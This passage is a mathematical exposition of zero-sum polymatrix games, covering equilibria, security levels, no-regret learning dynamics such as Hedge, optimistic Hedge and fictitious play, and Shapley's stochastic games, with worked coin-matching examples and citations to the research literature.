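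If C ever shows tails (r < 1), B's best response is to always show tails. C's best response to that is to always show heads, which contradicts r < 1. So in equilibrium C always shows heads, and B gets 0 with either face, because B wins on one edge what B loses on the other. Heads is a best response for C only if B shows heads at most half the time. The equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles with r = 1 and q ≤ 1/2, with payoffs (2q − 1, 0, 1 − 2q). If B always shows tails, the payoffs are (−1, 0, 1), and if B tosses a fair coin, they are (0, 0, 0), so neither A nor C has a value in this game.

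The range of payoffs exists only because the two edges have equal stakes. If A and B play for 0.99 pennies instead of 1, B tosses a fair coin in the only equilibrium and everyone gets 0. If they play for 1.01, B always shows tails and the payoffs are −1.01, 0.01 and 1. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou remarked that each player can be assigned a value if every edge carries the same zero-sum game and the game is non-degenerate, which excludes coincidental ties. Ties like B's may well be rare in practice, but near a tie, a tiny change in the stakes can change a player's payoff by a penny.

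### Security levels that sum to less than zero

Player A's security level is −1, because B can always show tails. B can guarantee 0 by showing heads at most half the time, but cannot guarantee more, because C might always show heads. C can guarantee 0 by tossing a fair coin, and B can prevent C from getting more by also tossing a fair coin.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
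| Payoff if B always shows tails | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff if B tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In any game, an equilibrium gives each player at least their security level, since they could always switch to a max-min strategy. If the security levels and the payoffs both sum to zero, no player can get more than their security level without another getting less than theirs, so each gets exactly their security level. With two players, both do sum to zero, because the minimax theorem makes the security levels v and −v. In the chain, the security levels sum to one penny less than the payoffs. Player A gets 2q of the extra penny and C gets the remaining 1 − 2q. B, who is indifferent, determines the split.

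The spare penny exists because B must play the same strategy against both opponents. To hold A down to −1, B must always show tails, but to hold C down to 0, B must toss a fair coin. In general, the security levels in a zero-sum polymatrix game sum to zero exactly when a single strategy profile holds every player down to their security level. The players' best-response payoffs sum to at least zero in any profile, and in such a profile they equal the security levels. The security levels can never sum to more than zero, because each player's equilibrium payoff is at least their security level and equilibrium payoffs sum to zero. Conversely, if the security levels sum to zero, every equilibrium is such a profile.

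Equilibrium payoffs can be unique even when the players' security levels sum to less than zero. In the earlier three-player game with the 2-penny bonus, the security levels are 0, 1 and −2, which sum to −1. The only equilibrium pays 0, 1 and −1, so player 3 gets the whole spare penny.

B, in the middle of the chain, has a value, and B's equilibrium strategies are exactly B's max-min strategies. The same is true of the central player in any star-shaped network with zero-sum edges. In equilibrium, each outer player minimises the centre's payoff on their shared edge, so the centre receives only what its strategy guarantees, which is at most its security level. The centre also receives at least its security level, so its equilibrium payoff equals that level.

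### Equilibrium strategies without a guarantee

C's only max-min strategy is to flip a fair coin, which C doesn't do in any of the equilibria. Always showing heads guarantees C only −1. In the equilibrium where everyone's payoff is 0, C risks getting −1, even though flipping a fair coin would have guaranteed 0.

Game theorists have long debated what to do in this position. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) recounts that John Harsanyi studied two-player games in which max-min play and equilibrium play yield the same payoff, and defended the max-min choice as rational. Aumann wrote of such games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". C has one reason to show heads, which is that heads earns more than tossing a fair coin whenever B shows tails more often than heads. But heads earns less whenever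 B shows heads more often, and B has no incentive to favour either side.

This failure doesn't depend on ties. In the game with the 2-penny bonus, tossing a fair coin is each of the three players' only max-min strategy, but no player does so in the game's only equilibrium.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, study what this means for an agent that trains against copies of itself and then meets new opponents. They define a player's vulnerability as their payoff in a profile minus the worst payoff their strategy could receive. In one of their examples, player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everyone gets 0. Either attacker could switch to player 0 without changing their own payoff, since the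 gain there would cancel the loss from leaving themselves open to the other attacker. If both switch, player 0 loses on both edges, whereas defending would have guaranteed 0.

The attackers don't need to coordinate to do this damage, because each neighbour in a polymatrix game affects a separate term of a player's payoff. The worst case arises when every neighbour minimises the term they affect. MacQueen and Wright use this to bound a player's vulnerability in equilibrium. Suppose that every edge is constant-sum and that, in every equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ on any single edge taken by itself. Then a player's vulnerability in equilibrium is at most γ times their number of neighbours. In the chain, γ is 2, because when B always shows tails, B could gain 2 on the edge with C by switching to heads. That switch would lower C's payoff from 1 to −1, so the bound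 is exact for C.

They also tested the idea on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small poker game with eight cards. Near the strategies that self-play learned, a constant-sum polymatrix game approximated the payoffs to within 0.009 on average, with γ averaging 0.004. The resulting bounds on vulnerability averaged 2.5 times the measured vulnerability. These bounds cover opponents who also learned by self-play, but an opponent who plays very differently could do more damage.

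### A triangle with interchangeable payoffs but not strategies

Now let A, B and C all play each other, with both faces available to everyone. Player A wins against B if their faces match, B wins against C if theirs match, and C wins against A if theirs match. Write x, y and z for each player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails. The payoffs are

- A: x(y − z)
- B: y(z − x)
- C: z(x − y)

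Suppose y > z in an equilibrium. Player A then always shows heads, so x = 1 > z. B's best response is to always show tails, so y = 0, which contradicts y > z. The case y < z fails in the same way, so y = z, and by symmetry all three numbers are equal. Conversely, if they are equal, every bracket is zero and nobody can gain by deviating. The equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles in which all three players show heads with the same probability.

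Each player gets 0 in every equilibrium, which is also each player's security level, but the players cannot choose their equilibrium strategies separately. All heads and all tails are both equilibria, yet if A shows tails while B and C show heads, C gets −2 and could get 2 by switching to tails. A player can therefore get less than the security level even when everyone uses an equilibrium strategy.

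The set of equilibria is nevertheless convex, because it is the set of optimal solutions of a linear program. Averaging two equilibria player by player therefore gives another equilibrium. In the triangle, the possible profiles form a cube, with one axis for each player's probability of heads, and the equilibria are the diagonal from all tails to all heads. In a product set, each player's strategy can be chosen independently, so a product set that included those two corners would include all eight, and the diagonal does not. In the game of the two friends who want to meet, the set of equilibria is not even convex, since the profile halfway between the two equilibria in which they meet is not an equilibrium.

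The difference from two-player games arises because a player can hurt others without lowering their own payoff. If everyone shows heads and B switches to tails, B still gets 0, but A loses 2 pennies and C gains them. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains, so in equilibrium nobody can hurt their opponent by deviating. De Wolf (1999), in *Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games*, studies a class of games with any number of players that keeps this feature. In these games, a change of strategy that benefits the player who makes it never benefits anyone else, and a change that leaves that player's payoff the same leaves everyone's the same. De Wolf proves that every equilibrium then gives each player their security level, and that equilibrium strategies guarantee it. In one example, three sellers each charge 89, 95 or 99 for the same good,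 and the cheapest sellers share the customers. A seller who charges 89 earns at least 29.7 per customer whatever the others do, which is also the equilibrium payoff.

Games on networks like the triangle often have many equilibria. Bailey (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games*, considers polymatrix games with zero-sum edges in which strategies are unrestricted vectors of real numbers. If the players' vectors have an odd number of components in total, the equilibrium is never unique. The equilibria solve a linear system whose matrix changes sign when transposed, and such a matrix has determinant zero if its size is odd. The triangle has three components, one for each player, and still has a whole line of equilibria when the stakes on its edges change. Bailey's theorem doesn't carry over directly to probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The game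 with the 2-penny bonus also has three components, but its equilibrium is unique because player 3's probability of heads has reached zero.

### Why equilibrium collapse survives

Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions s from a coarse correlated equilibrium z. Let x̂ᵢ be the marginal distribution of player i's action, and let wᵢ = E[uᵢ(s)] be player i's average payoff. We want to show that the players are also in equilibrium if each draws independently from their own marginal.

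Consider a player i who opts out and always plays action t. Their payoff is a sum over neighbours, so

E[uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ)] = Σⱼ E[uᵢⱼ(t, sⱼ)] = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(t, x̂ⱼ) = uᵢ(t, x̂₋ᵢ).

This step needs pairwise payoffs. Each term depends on one neighbour's action, so only that neighbour's marginal matters, however the mediator correlates the neighbours with each other. By the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, opting out doesn't pay, and therefore

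wᵢ ≥ maxₜ uᵢ(t, x̂₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x̂).

Because the game is zero-sum, the payoffs sum to zero in every draw, so Σᵢ wᵢ = 0, and under independent play, so Σᵢ uᵢ(x̂) = 0. The two ends of the inequality therefore have the same sum over all players, so they must be equal for every player. Hence uᵢ(x̂) = maxₜ uᵢ(t, x̂₋ᵢ), and x̂ is a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues finish the proof slightly differently, by observing that x̂ and w solve their linear program with objective value zero. The argument also shows that each player earns the same on average without a mediator.

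In the triangle, a mediator could pick one player at random to show tails and have the other two show heads. In each of the three possible draws, one player loses 2 pennies and would like to switch, so none is an equilibrium. But a player who instead commits to heads or tails before the draw still averages 0, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player shows heads with probability 2/3, and because these marginals are equal, they form a Nash equilibrium.

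The example of the two friends shows why the proof needs both assumptions. When they alternate together between the cinema and the concert, each averages 1.5, while independent coin tosses would give each 0.75. Their game is pairwise, so the inequalities hold, but they are strict because the total payoff isn't constant. Adding a bystander who loses 3 whenever the friends meet makes the game zero-sum, but the pairwise step of the proof then fails. The bystander averages −3 under the mediator and −1.5 under independent play, which violates wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(x̂). This extra loss of 1.5 equals the friends' combined gain from coordinating.

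The same steps give an approximate version. If none of the n players can gain more than ε by opting out, the equilibrium gap of the marginals is at most nε. MacQueen and Wright state the corresponding bound for each player's gain. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) extends the collapse to games with several states if a single player controls the transitions in each state.

### In what sense this generalises the minimax theorem

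In a polymatrix game, the most a player can guarantee still equals the least the others can hold them to. A player's payoff is a sum of terms, one for each neighbour, so we can treat all the neighbours as one opponent and apply the minimax theorem. The player's equilibrium payoff can be higher than this amount, because the neighbours also play other games.

Cai and Daskalakis call their result a generalisation of the minimax theorem because it implies that the equilibria form a convex set, that an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, and that no-regret learning converges to equilibrium. The name is fair for the game as a whole, but the theorem does not give individual players a value or a safe equilibrium strategy. A player who wants safety can still compute a max-min strategy with a linear program, using only their own payoffs. In the chain example, however, player C's max-min strategy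 is not part of any equilibrium.

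## No-regret learning in polymatrix games

The linear program requires the payoffs of every edge, and in a large network perhaps nobody knows them all. Players can instead learn from repeated play, each observing only what their own actions would have earned. If they are all no-regret learners, their average play approaches the set of equilibria of any zero-sum polymatrix game.

### Regret and the equilibrium gap

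Suppose n players meet for T rounds. Let xᵗ be the profile of mixed strategies in round t, and let x̄ be average play. Player i's regret is

Rᵢ = maxₛ Σₜ uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(xᵗ).

The proof uses pairwise payoffs once, to replace the neighbours' changing strategies by their averages:

Σₜ uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢᵗ) = Σⱼ Σₜ uᵢⱼ(s, xⱼᵗ) = T Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(s, x̄ⱼ) = T uᵢ(s, x̄₋ᵢ).

This step would fail if a payoff depended jointly on two neighbours, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

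Now add up the regrets. The game is zero-sum, so the payoffs that the players actually received cancel in every round:

(R₁ + … + Rₙ)/T = Σᵢ maxₛ uᵢ(s, x̄₋ᵢ).

The equilibrium gap of average play is the right-hand side minus Σᵢ uᵢ(x̄). That last sum is also zero, which is the second use of the zero-sum condition. Therefore

gap(x̄) = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/T.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that this identity holds exactly after any number of rounds. Since the gap can't be negative, the regrets can't sum to less than zero.

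Without the zero-sum condition, the sum of the players' regrets can differ from the gap of their average play. For the two friends who alternate between the cinema and the concert, the regrets sum to −1 per evening, but the gap is 0.5. The difference of 1.5 is their combined gain from coordinating.

### How the bound grows with the network

Let every edge have payoffs between −1 and 1, and let all players have m actions and run Hedge. A player with dᵢ neighbours can win or lose up to dᵢ per round, so the two-player regret bound grows by a factor of dᵢ, provided the player divides the step size by dᵢ. Each edge has two ends, so with E edges in total

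gap(x̄) ≤ Σᵢ dᵢ √(2 ln m / T) = 2E √(2 ln m / T).

For matching pennies on every edge and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are as follows.

| Network | Edges | Bound on the gap | Bound per player, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 1 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Ring of 10 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Ring of 100 | 100 | 2.4 | 0.024 |
| 10 players who all meet | 45 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 players who all meet | 4,950 | 117 | 1.2 |

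The average gain from deviating depends on how many neighbours the players have, so guaranteeing an average gain of at most 0.01 takes about 55,000 rounds in a ring of any length. It takes about 1.1 million rounds when ten players all play each other.

An individual player can be further from a best response than their own regret suggests. Player i's possible gain at x̄ is

Rᵢ/T + [average payoff received − uᵢ(x̄)].

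The brackets sum to zero over all players, but one player's bracket can be positive, so the safe bound for a single player is the whole gap.

### What a single learner can count on

As in a matrix game, a learner's average payoff is at least their security level minus Rᵢ/T, because regret is measured against every fixed strategy, including a max-min strategy. This holds however the opponents play, even if they collude, and the payoffs need not be pairwise or zero-sum.

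The guarantee says nothing about which equilibrium payoff a player will get. In the chain where B must show the same face to A and C, player C has a security level of 0 but can earn anything from 0 to 1 in equilibrium. Suppose B and C both run Hedge with a very small step size, and let q and r be their probabilities of heads. B's log-odds of heads fall at a rate proportional to 4(1 − r), and C's rise at a rate proportional to 2(1 − 2q). It follows that the product

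q(1 − q)r²

stays constant while play moves towards r = 1, where C always shows heads. If both players start with fair coins, the product is 1/16, so B ends up showing heads 6.7 percent of the time. C then earns 0.87 per round and A loses as much. If C starts at 90 percent heads instead, B ends at 28 percent and C earns only 0.44.

Learning speed also affects the outcome. Starting from fair coins, if C learns four times as fast as B, C ends up with 0.54 instead of 0.87. This is because B moves away from heads only while C still sometimes shows tails, and C soon stops showing tails when it learns fast. All these outcomes are equilibria, and no player has any regret in the long run.

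### Why play cycles

Strategies in the chain converge because C stops playing one of its actions. If a game has an equilibrium that uses every action, standard learning dynamics keep cycling around it.

Hedge belongs to a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the strategy that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. An entropy penalty gives Hedge, and a squared-distance penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

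For Hedge, we can measure the distance from an equilibrium x\* by

D(x) = Σᵢ Σₛ xᵢ\*(s) ln(xᵢ\*(s)/xᵢ(s)).

With infinitesimal steps, and time scaled by the step size, D changes at the rate

dD/dt = Σᵢ uᵢ(x) − Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ\*, x₋ᵢ).

The first sum is zero because the game is zero-sum. By the symmetry behind the linear program, exchanging the two profiles in the second sum reverses its sign, so the rate equals Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ\*). If x\* uses every action, each player is indifferent between all their actions against x\*, so the rate is the sum of the equilibrium payoffs, which is zero. The distance therefore never changes, and play can't approach the equilibrium. If some action does worse than the others against x\*, the distance shrinks as long as a player keeps using that action.

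The constant product in the chain follows from the same law, applied to the equilibrium in which B tosses a fair coin and both B and C happen to be indifferent.

Ota and Fujimoto (2025), in *The Hamiltonian of Poly-matrix Zero-sum Games*, derive the conservation law for the whole family from classical mechanics, assuming that every edge is zero-sum. They treat the players' strategies as positions and the running totals as momenta. The system's energy, which physicists call the Hamiltonian, is then the sum of all players' payoffs, which is always zero. Noether's theorem links each symmetry of such a system to a conserved quantity. For example, adding the same number to all of a player's totals doesn't change the strategy, and the matching conserved quantity is the sum of the player's probabilities, which stays at one. Another symmetry implies that the distance from a fully mixed equilibrium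 stays constant.

They illustrate this with a three-player version of matching pennies, in which play loops around a line of equilibria. In the triangle from the previous section, the sum of the three players' log-odds also stays constant under Hedge, so the starting point determines which equilibrium on the line the players' strategies circle.

### Optimistic updates

With steps of finite size, Hedge spirals outwards instead of circling. Optimistic Hedge corrects this by counting the most recent payoffs twice:

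xᵢᵗ⁺¹(s) ∝ exp(η [Σₖ uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢᵏ) + uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢᵗ)]),

where k runs from 1 to t. The extra term serves as a forecast that the next round will resemble this one. Players then respond to where their opponents are heading, instead of only to where they have been.

Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round of optimistic Hedge multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about √(1 − η²), while ordinary Hedge multiplies it by about √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance halves every 137 rounds under optimistic Hedge and doubles every 139 rounds under ordinary Hedge. If the row player starts at 51 percent heads, the swings in that percentage after 420 rounds are about a tenth of a point under optimistic Hedge and about 8 points under ordinary Hedge.

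Ota and Fujimoto derive a similar correction using ideas from mechanics. They add friction equal to a small multiple of the rate at which each action's payoff is changing. The distance from a fully mixed equilibrium then falls, and play converges. For very small friction, their dynamics coincide with the continuous-time version of optimistic learning.

Optimism also lowers regret. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, start from a known bound for optimistic learners:

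regret ≤ α + β · (movement of the payoffs) − γ · (movement of the learner's strategy),

where movement means the sum of squared changes from round to round. A player's payoffs move only when other players' strategies do. With a step size of at most 1/(4(n − 1)), the negative terms, summed over all players, are at least twice the positive ones. The total regret is then at most a constant minus a multiple of the total movement. But in a zero-sum polymatrix game the total regret is never negative, so the total movement stays below a constant however long the players continue.

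For total payoffs between −1 and 1, each player's regret therefore never exceeds 8n ln m, while the Hedge bound grows with √T. Because total movement is bounded, the players' strategies must barely change in some round, and an optimistic learner whose strategy barely changes is close to a best response. Anagnostides and colleagues deduce that within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², some round's strategies form an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. The proof works for smooth penalties such as squared distance, but not for the entropy penalty of optimistic Hedge. It also doesn't guarantee an ε-equilibrium in every later round, though the players could stop once they reach the desired precision.

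### Rates for the current strategy

*Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games* (Ao, Cen and Chi, 2022) proves a convergence rate for the last iterate, but to a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player i chooses action s with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ)/τ), so better actions are more likely but not certain. A zero-sum polymatrix game has exactly one such equilibrium for each "temperature" τ > 0. An optimistic Hedge update that gradually forgets old payoffs converges to it, and with learning rate η, each round multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ητ.

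The permitted step size depends on the largest number of neighbours any player has, so the total number of players barely matters. In a ring of matching pennies games with τ = 0.1, the step size can be 1/8, and the bound on the distance to the quantal response equilibrium halves every 55 rounds, whether the ring has ten players or a thousand. At that equilibrium, a player could still gain up to τ ln m, or 0.07 here, by changing strategy. Lowering τ reduces that gain but slows convergence. Up to logarithmic factors, reaching an ε-equilibrium takes a number of rounds proportional to the largest number of neighbours divided by ε.

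The added randomness also affects how payoffs are divided among the players. In the chain, as τ tends to zero, B's strategy tends to a fair coin flip and every player's payoff tends to 0. Hedge without the added randomness, started from fair coin flips, gave C a payoff of 0.87.

Ao and colleagues also study delayed payoff information. If each report arrives after a random delay of at most g rounds, the number of rounds needed grows with (g + 1)²/ε². If the delay is constant and known, the players can restore the 1/ε dependence by taking a larger forecasting step that covers the missing rounds. In simulations with ten players, ten actions each and a constant delay of 50 rounds, the method converged faster with the larger step.

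Cai, Luo and colleagues point out that methods like this require choosing τ to suit the planned number of rounds, and that the guarantee then covers only the end of the run. Players who know when the run ends could get a similar guarantee by using any low-regret algorithm until the last round and then playing their average strategies.

In their own method, each player privately runs optimistic Hedge to generate hidden strategies, but in every round plays the average of the hidden strategies so far. To update Hedge, a player needs to know what each action would have earned against the others' hidden strategies, which nobody plays. The player can recover these payoffs because they are linear in the neighbours' strategies. If a neighbour's average was 50 percent heads after nine rounds and is 52 percent after ten, the tenth hidden strategy must have been 10 · 52 − 9 · 50 = 70 percent heads.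 The same subtraction works on payoffs, so the players never need to see each other's strategies.

The current strategy of the new method is therefore the average play of the old one. For total payoffs between 0 and 1 and η ≤ 1/(2(n − 1)), its gap after T rounds is at most

(ln m₁ + … + ln mₙ)/(ηT),

where mᵢ is player i's number of actions. For ten players who all meet at matching pennies, with the payoffs in their original units, the bound is 0.22 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0022 after a million. The corresponding bounds for the average play of Hedge are 1.1 and 0.11. In a large, sparse network the advantage takes longer to appear, because the step size shrinks as the number of players grows. In a ring of 100, the new bound overtakes Hedge's only after about 54,000 rounds.

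The subtraction works only if every player follows the method. Against opponents who don't, a player can monitor their own regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the regret grows faster than ln T.

The 1/T rate matches the best known two-player rate that holds uniformly across games, and Cai, Luo and colleagues note that no method using only such payoff information can improve on it. Tsuchiya shows that, for two players with m and n actions, the sum of the players' regrets under optimistic Hedge is at most 2(ln m + ln n) + 1, and that only the final 1 could be improved. In matching pennies, this bound puts the gap of average play below 0.0004 after 10,000 rounds. The last iterate of plain optimistic Hedge converges at a geometric rate in games with a unique equilibrium, but that rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily slow. Fasoulakis and colleagues say the best attainable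 rate for two-player zero-sum games is still not fully understood.

### Learning from one's own payoffs alone

So far, players have observed what each of their actions would have earned. Under bandit feedback, they see only the payoff of the action they took. The subtraction must then use estimates, and it multiplies any error in the average after t steps by t in the recovered payoff.

Cai, Luo and colleagues therefore have the players keep each strategy fixed for a long block of rounds, and mix in a little uniform play so that they try every action. The length of block t grows as t⁴, so T rounds contain about T^(1/5) blocks. The error after t blocks is about 1/t. After T rounds it is therefore about T^(−1/5) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes roughly 32 times as many rounds.

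*The Harder Path* (2026) and related work have since settled much of the two-player case. That paper studies the best last-iterate rate when the players learn separately from bandit feedback. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* that the optimal rate is T^(−1/3) in expectation and T^(−1/4) with high probability. According to *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), earlier methods either coupled the two players or had guarantees only near a chosen horizon. Because a two-player game is also a polymatrix game, no faster rate can hold for polymatrix games in general.

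| Feedback | Strategy | Two players | Zero-sum polymatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of every action | Average | 1/T | 1/T |
| Payoff of every action | Current | 1/T | 1/T |
| Own payoff only | Average | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) |
| Own payoff only | Current, with high probability | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/5) |

Current strategies converge more slowly because players have to explore without ever playing badly. Hait and colleagues give an example in which the row player's losses are (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, −ε) and (0, ε, 0) in the three rows. If both players choose their third action, the gap is 2ε. But they can learn ε only when one plays the second action and the other plays the third, where the gap is 1 + ε. If each player also sees the opponent's action, as when a company can see a competitor's prices, the current strategies can also converge at a rate of T^(−1/2).

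### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is an older and simpler rule, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player counts how often each of the others has used each action, and plays a best response to those frequencies. This amounts to Hedge with an infinite step size. Like any deterministic rule, it isn't a no-regret algorithm, but it can still find an equilibrium when every player uses it.

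Christian Ewerhart and Kremena Valkanova proved in *Fictitious Play in Networks* (2020) that it does so in zero-sum polymatrix games. The continuous-time argument is short. Let b be the profile of best responses to the current frequencies x, so that x moves towards b at the rate (b − x)/t. In the matrix notation used for the linear program, the equilibrium gap is bᵀRx. While b stays the same, the gap changes at the rate

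bᵀR(b − x)/t = −gap/t,

because bᵀRb = 0 in a zero-sum game. When the best responses change, the old and new ones are equally good, so the gap doesn't jump. It therefore falls in proportion to 1/t, regardless of the size of the network.

Discrete play also converges, but can do so much more slowly. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, note that in two-player games with k actions each, the gap may shrink only like T^(−1/k). At that rate, halving the gap with ten actions each would take 1,024 times as many rounds. They prove that under optimistic fictitious play, which counts the latest round twice, the summed regret stays bounded in two-player games with two actions each and a unique equilibrium that uses all of them. In their experiments, it also stayed bounded over 10,000 rounds in games with 15 actions, while the regret of ordinary fictitious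 play grew roughly like √T.

Tracking every player's actions in a network is a burden. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, consider games in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action, but not on who they are. Their players record only these counts. Since payoffs are sums over opponents, the counts determine the same expected payoffs as individual records would, so the players choose the same actions as in ordinary fictitious play. The method therefore converges in zero-sum polymatrix games, as ordinary fictitious play does.

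The smaller payoff tables of polymatrix games help most when players must estimate their payoffs from experience. With five players and three actions each, a player's table has 45 entries instead of 243. Kara and Başar have players update these estimates faster than their beliefs about each other, and occasionally explore at random. They prove that the frequencies of play converge to a neighbourhood of the equilibria, and that this neighbourhood can be made as small as desired by exploring less often.

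Kara and Başar tested the method on four players who all play rock-paper-scissors with each other, with random noise of up to 4 points added to each player's payoff. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action a third of the time. With a 10 percent chance of exploring in each round, the aggregate version estimated payoffs faster than ordinary fictitious play. It also approached the equilibrium faster than both ordinary fictitious play and a method in which players ignore each other's actions. All players explored in the same rounds, which requires some coordination, but Kara and Başar expect the result to extend to independent exploration. Players could also use tables of 9 entries instead of 30 by exploiting the fact that payoffs are pairwise.

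## Shapley's theorem for stochastic games

In the repeated games so far, the players faced the same payoffs in every round. In a stochastic game, their actions also affect which game they play next, so a player may have to give up some payoff now to reach a better position later. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, proved that, when two players have opposite interests, such a game has a value from every starting position. Each player also has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. (The theorem has nothing to do with the "Shapley value", a rule for sharing the gains from cooperation that Shapley published in the same year.)

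### The model

A stochastic game has finitely many states, and each state has its own matrix game. In state k, the row player picks an action i and the column player simultaneously picks an action j. The column player then pays the row player r(k, i, j), and the game either stops with probability s(k, i, j) or moves to state l with probability p(l | k, i, j). These probabilities add up to one. Both players see the new state before they choose again. The row player tries to maximize the expected total payment, and the column player tries to minimize it.

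Shapley assumed that the game has a positive chance of stopping at every stage, whatever the players do. Let s be the smallest of these stopping probabilities and M the largest payment in absolute value. The chance that the game is still running after t stages is at most (1 − s)ᵗ. As Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, notes, the expected total is therefore at most

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

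A variant of matching pennies is an example. If both players show heads, the column player pays 1 penny, and with probability 1/2 they play again. If both show tails, the column player pays 1 penny and the game ends. If the faces differ, the game ends without a payment. The players have a choice only in the starting state.

Most later work replaces the chance of stopping with a discount factor γ. The game never stops, but a payment at stage t is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, notes that the analysis of the two models is equivalent. For one direction, suppose a game stops with probability 1 − γ after every stage. A payment planned for stage t is then made only if the game reaches that stage, which happens with probability γᵗ⁻¹.

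In the other direction, the stopping probabilities may vary with the state and the actions. We set γ = 1 − s and add a terminal state in which nobody ever pays anything. The new transition probabilities are

q(l | k, i, j) = p(l | k, i, j)/γ,

and whatever is missing from a total of one becomes the probability of moving to the terminal state. Suppose the game stops with probability 0.1 after one pair of actions and 0.4 after another, and these are the only two possibilities. Then γ is 0.9. After the first pair, the new game always continues. After the second it continues with probability 2/3, because 0.9 · 2/3 = 0.6. Since γq = p, every pair of strategies has the same expected payoff in both games.

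Discounting and random stopping are equivalent only in expected payoffs. If a player receives 1 penny at every stage and γ = 1/2, the discounted total is always 2 pennies. If the game stops with probability 1/2 after each stage, the total is 1 penny half of the time and occasionally much more, with an average of 2 pennies.

Many authors also multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as a single payment. This changes the value but not the optimal strategies. The rest of this section omits that factor and uses transition probabilities q that add up to one. In the pennies game, γ is 1/2, and every outcome except double heads leads to the terminal state.

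### Why the minimax theorem is not enough

A strategy can depend on the whole history of states and actions. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, distinguishes two simpler kinds. A Markov strategy depends on the current state and the stage number, and a stationary strategy depends only on the current state.

If the players agree to stop after a fixed number of stages, each has finitely many pure strategies, which never randomise. Von Neumann's theorem then gives the game a value, as Renault (2019) points out in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*. But the matrix is enormous even for three stages. With two states and two actions per player, a pure strategy specifies an action for each of 73 possible histories, so each player has 2⁷³ pure strategies, or nearly 10²². Renault notes that a more general minimax theorem gives the infinite discounted game a value too. Neither theorem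 shows that either player can play optimally without remembering the history.

We might instead try to apply the minimax theorem to stationary strategies directly. Suppose that in the pennies game the row player shows heads with probability x at every stage and the column player with probability y. Their expected total V satisfies

V = xy(1 + γV) + (1 − x)(1 − y),

because after double heads they are back where they started. Solving for V gives

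V = [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)] / (1 − γxy).

The minimax theorem for matrix games needs a payoff that is linear in each player's strategy, but this payoff is a ratio. With γ = 1/2, it is 2 if both players always show heads, 1 if both always show tails, and 0 if one always shows heads and the other always tails. If the payoff were bilinear, it would be (2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75 when both players toss fair coins. The actual payoff is 4/7, or about 0.57, because players who toss a new coin at every stage rarely get a long run of double heads.

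With several states, V becomes a vector with one entry per state. It satisfies V = r(x, y) + γQ(x, y)V, where r(x, y) lists the expected payments and Q(x, y) is the matrix of transition probabilities. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) solve this system by Cramer's rule in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, expressing each entry of V as a ratio of two determinants.

More general minimax theorems allow payoffs that aren't linear, but they typically require that the average of two strategies is never worse than both. Stationary strategies can violate this condition even when there is only one player. Suppose γ = 1/2 and that in state 1 a player can either take half a penny and stop, or move on to state 2. In state 2 the player can take 1 penny or nothing, and then the game ends. One plan is to move on and take the penny, which is worth 1/2. Another is to stop in state 1 and take nothing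 in state 2, which is also worth 1/2 because state 2 is never reached. The average of the two plans is to toss a coin in each state, which is worth only 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

Each player could instead pick a pure stationary strategy at random before the game and stick to it. This makes the payoff bilinear again. In the pennies game, the resulting matrix has entries 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its value is 2/3, and the row player commits to heads with probability 1/3. But the column player can hold the row player to an average of only 1/3 by showing heads at the first stage and switching to tails if the game continues, because the game continues only if the row player has committed to heads.

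### The Shapley operator

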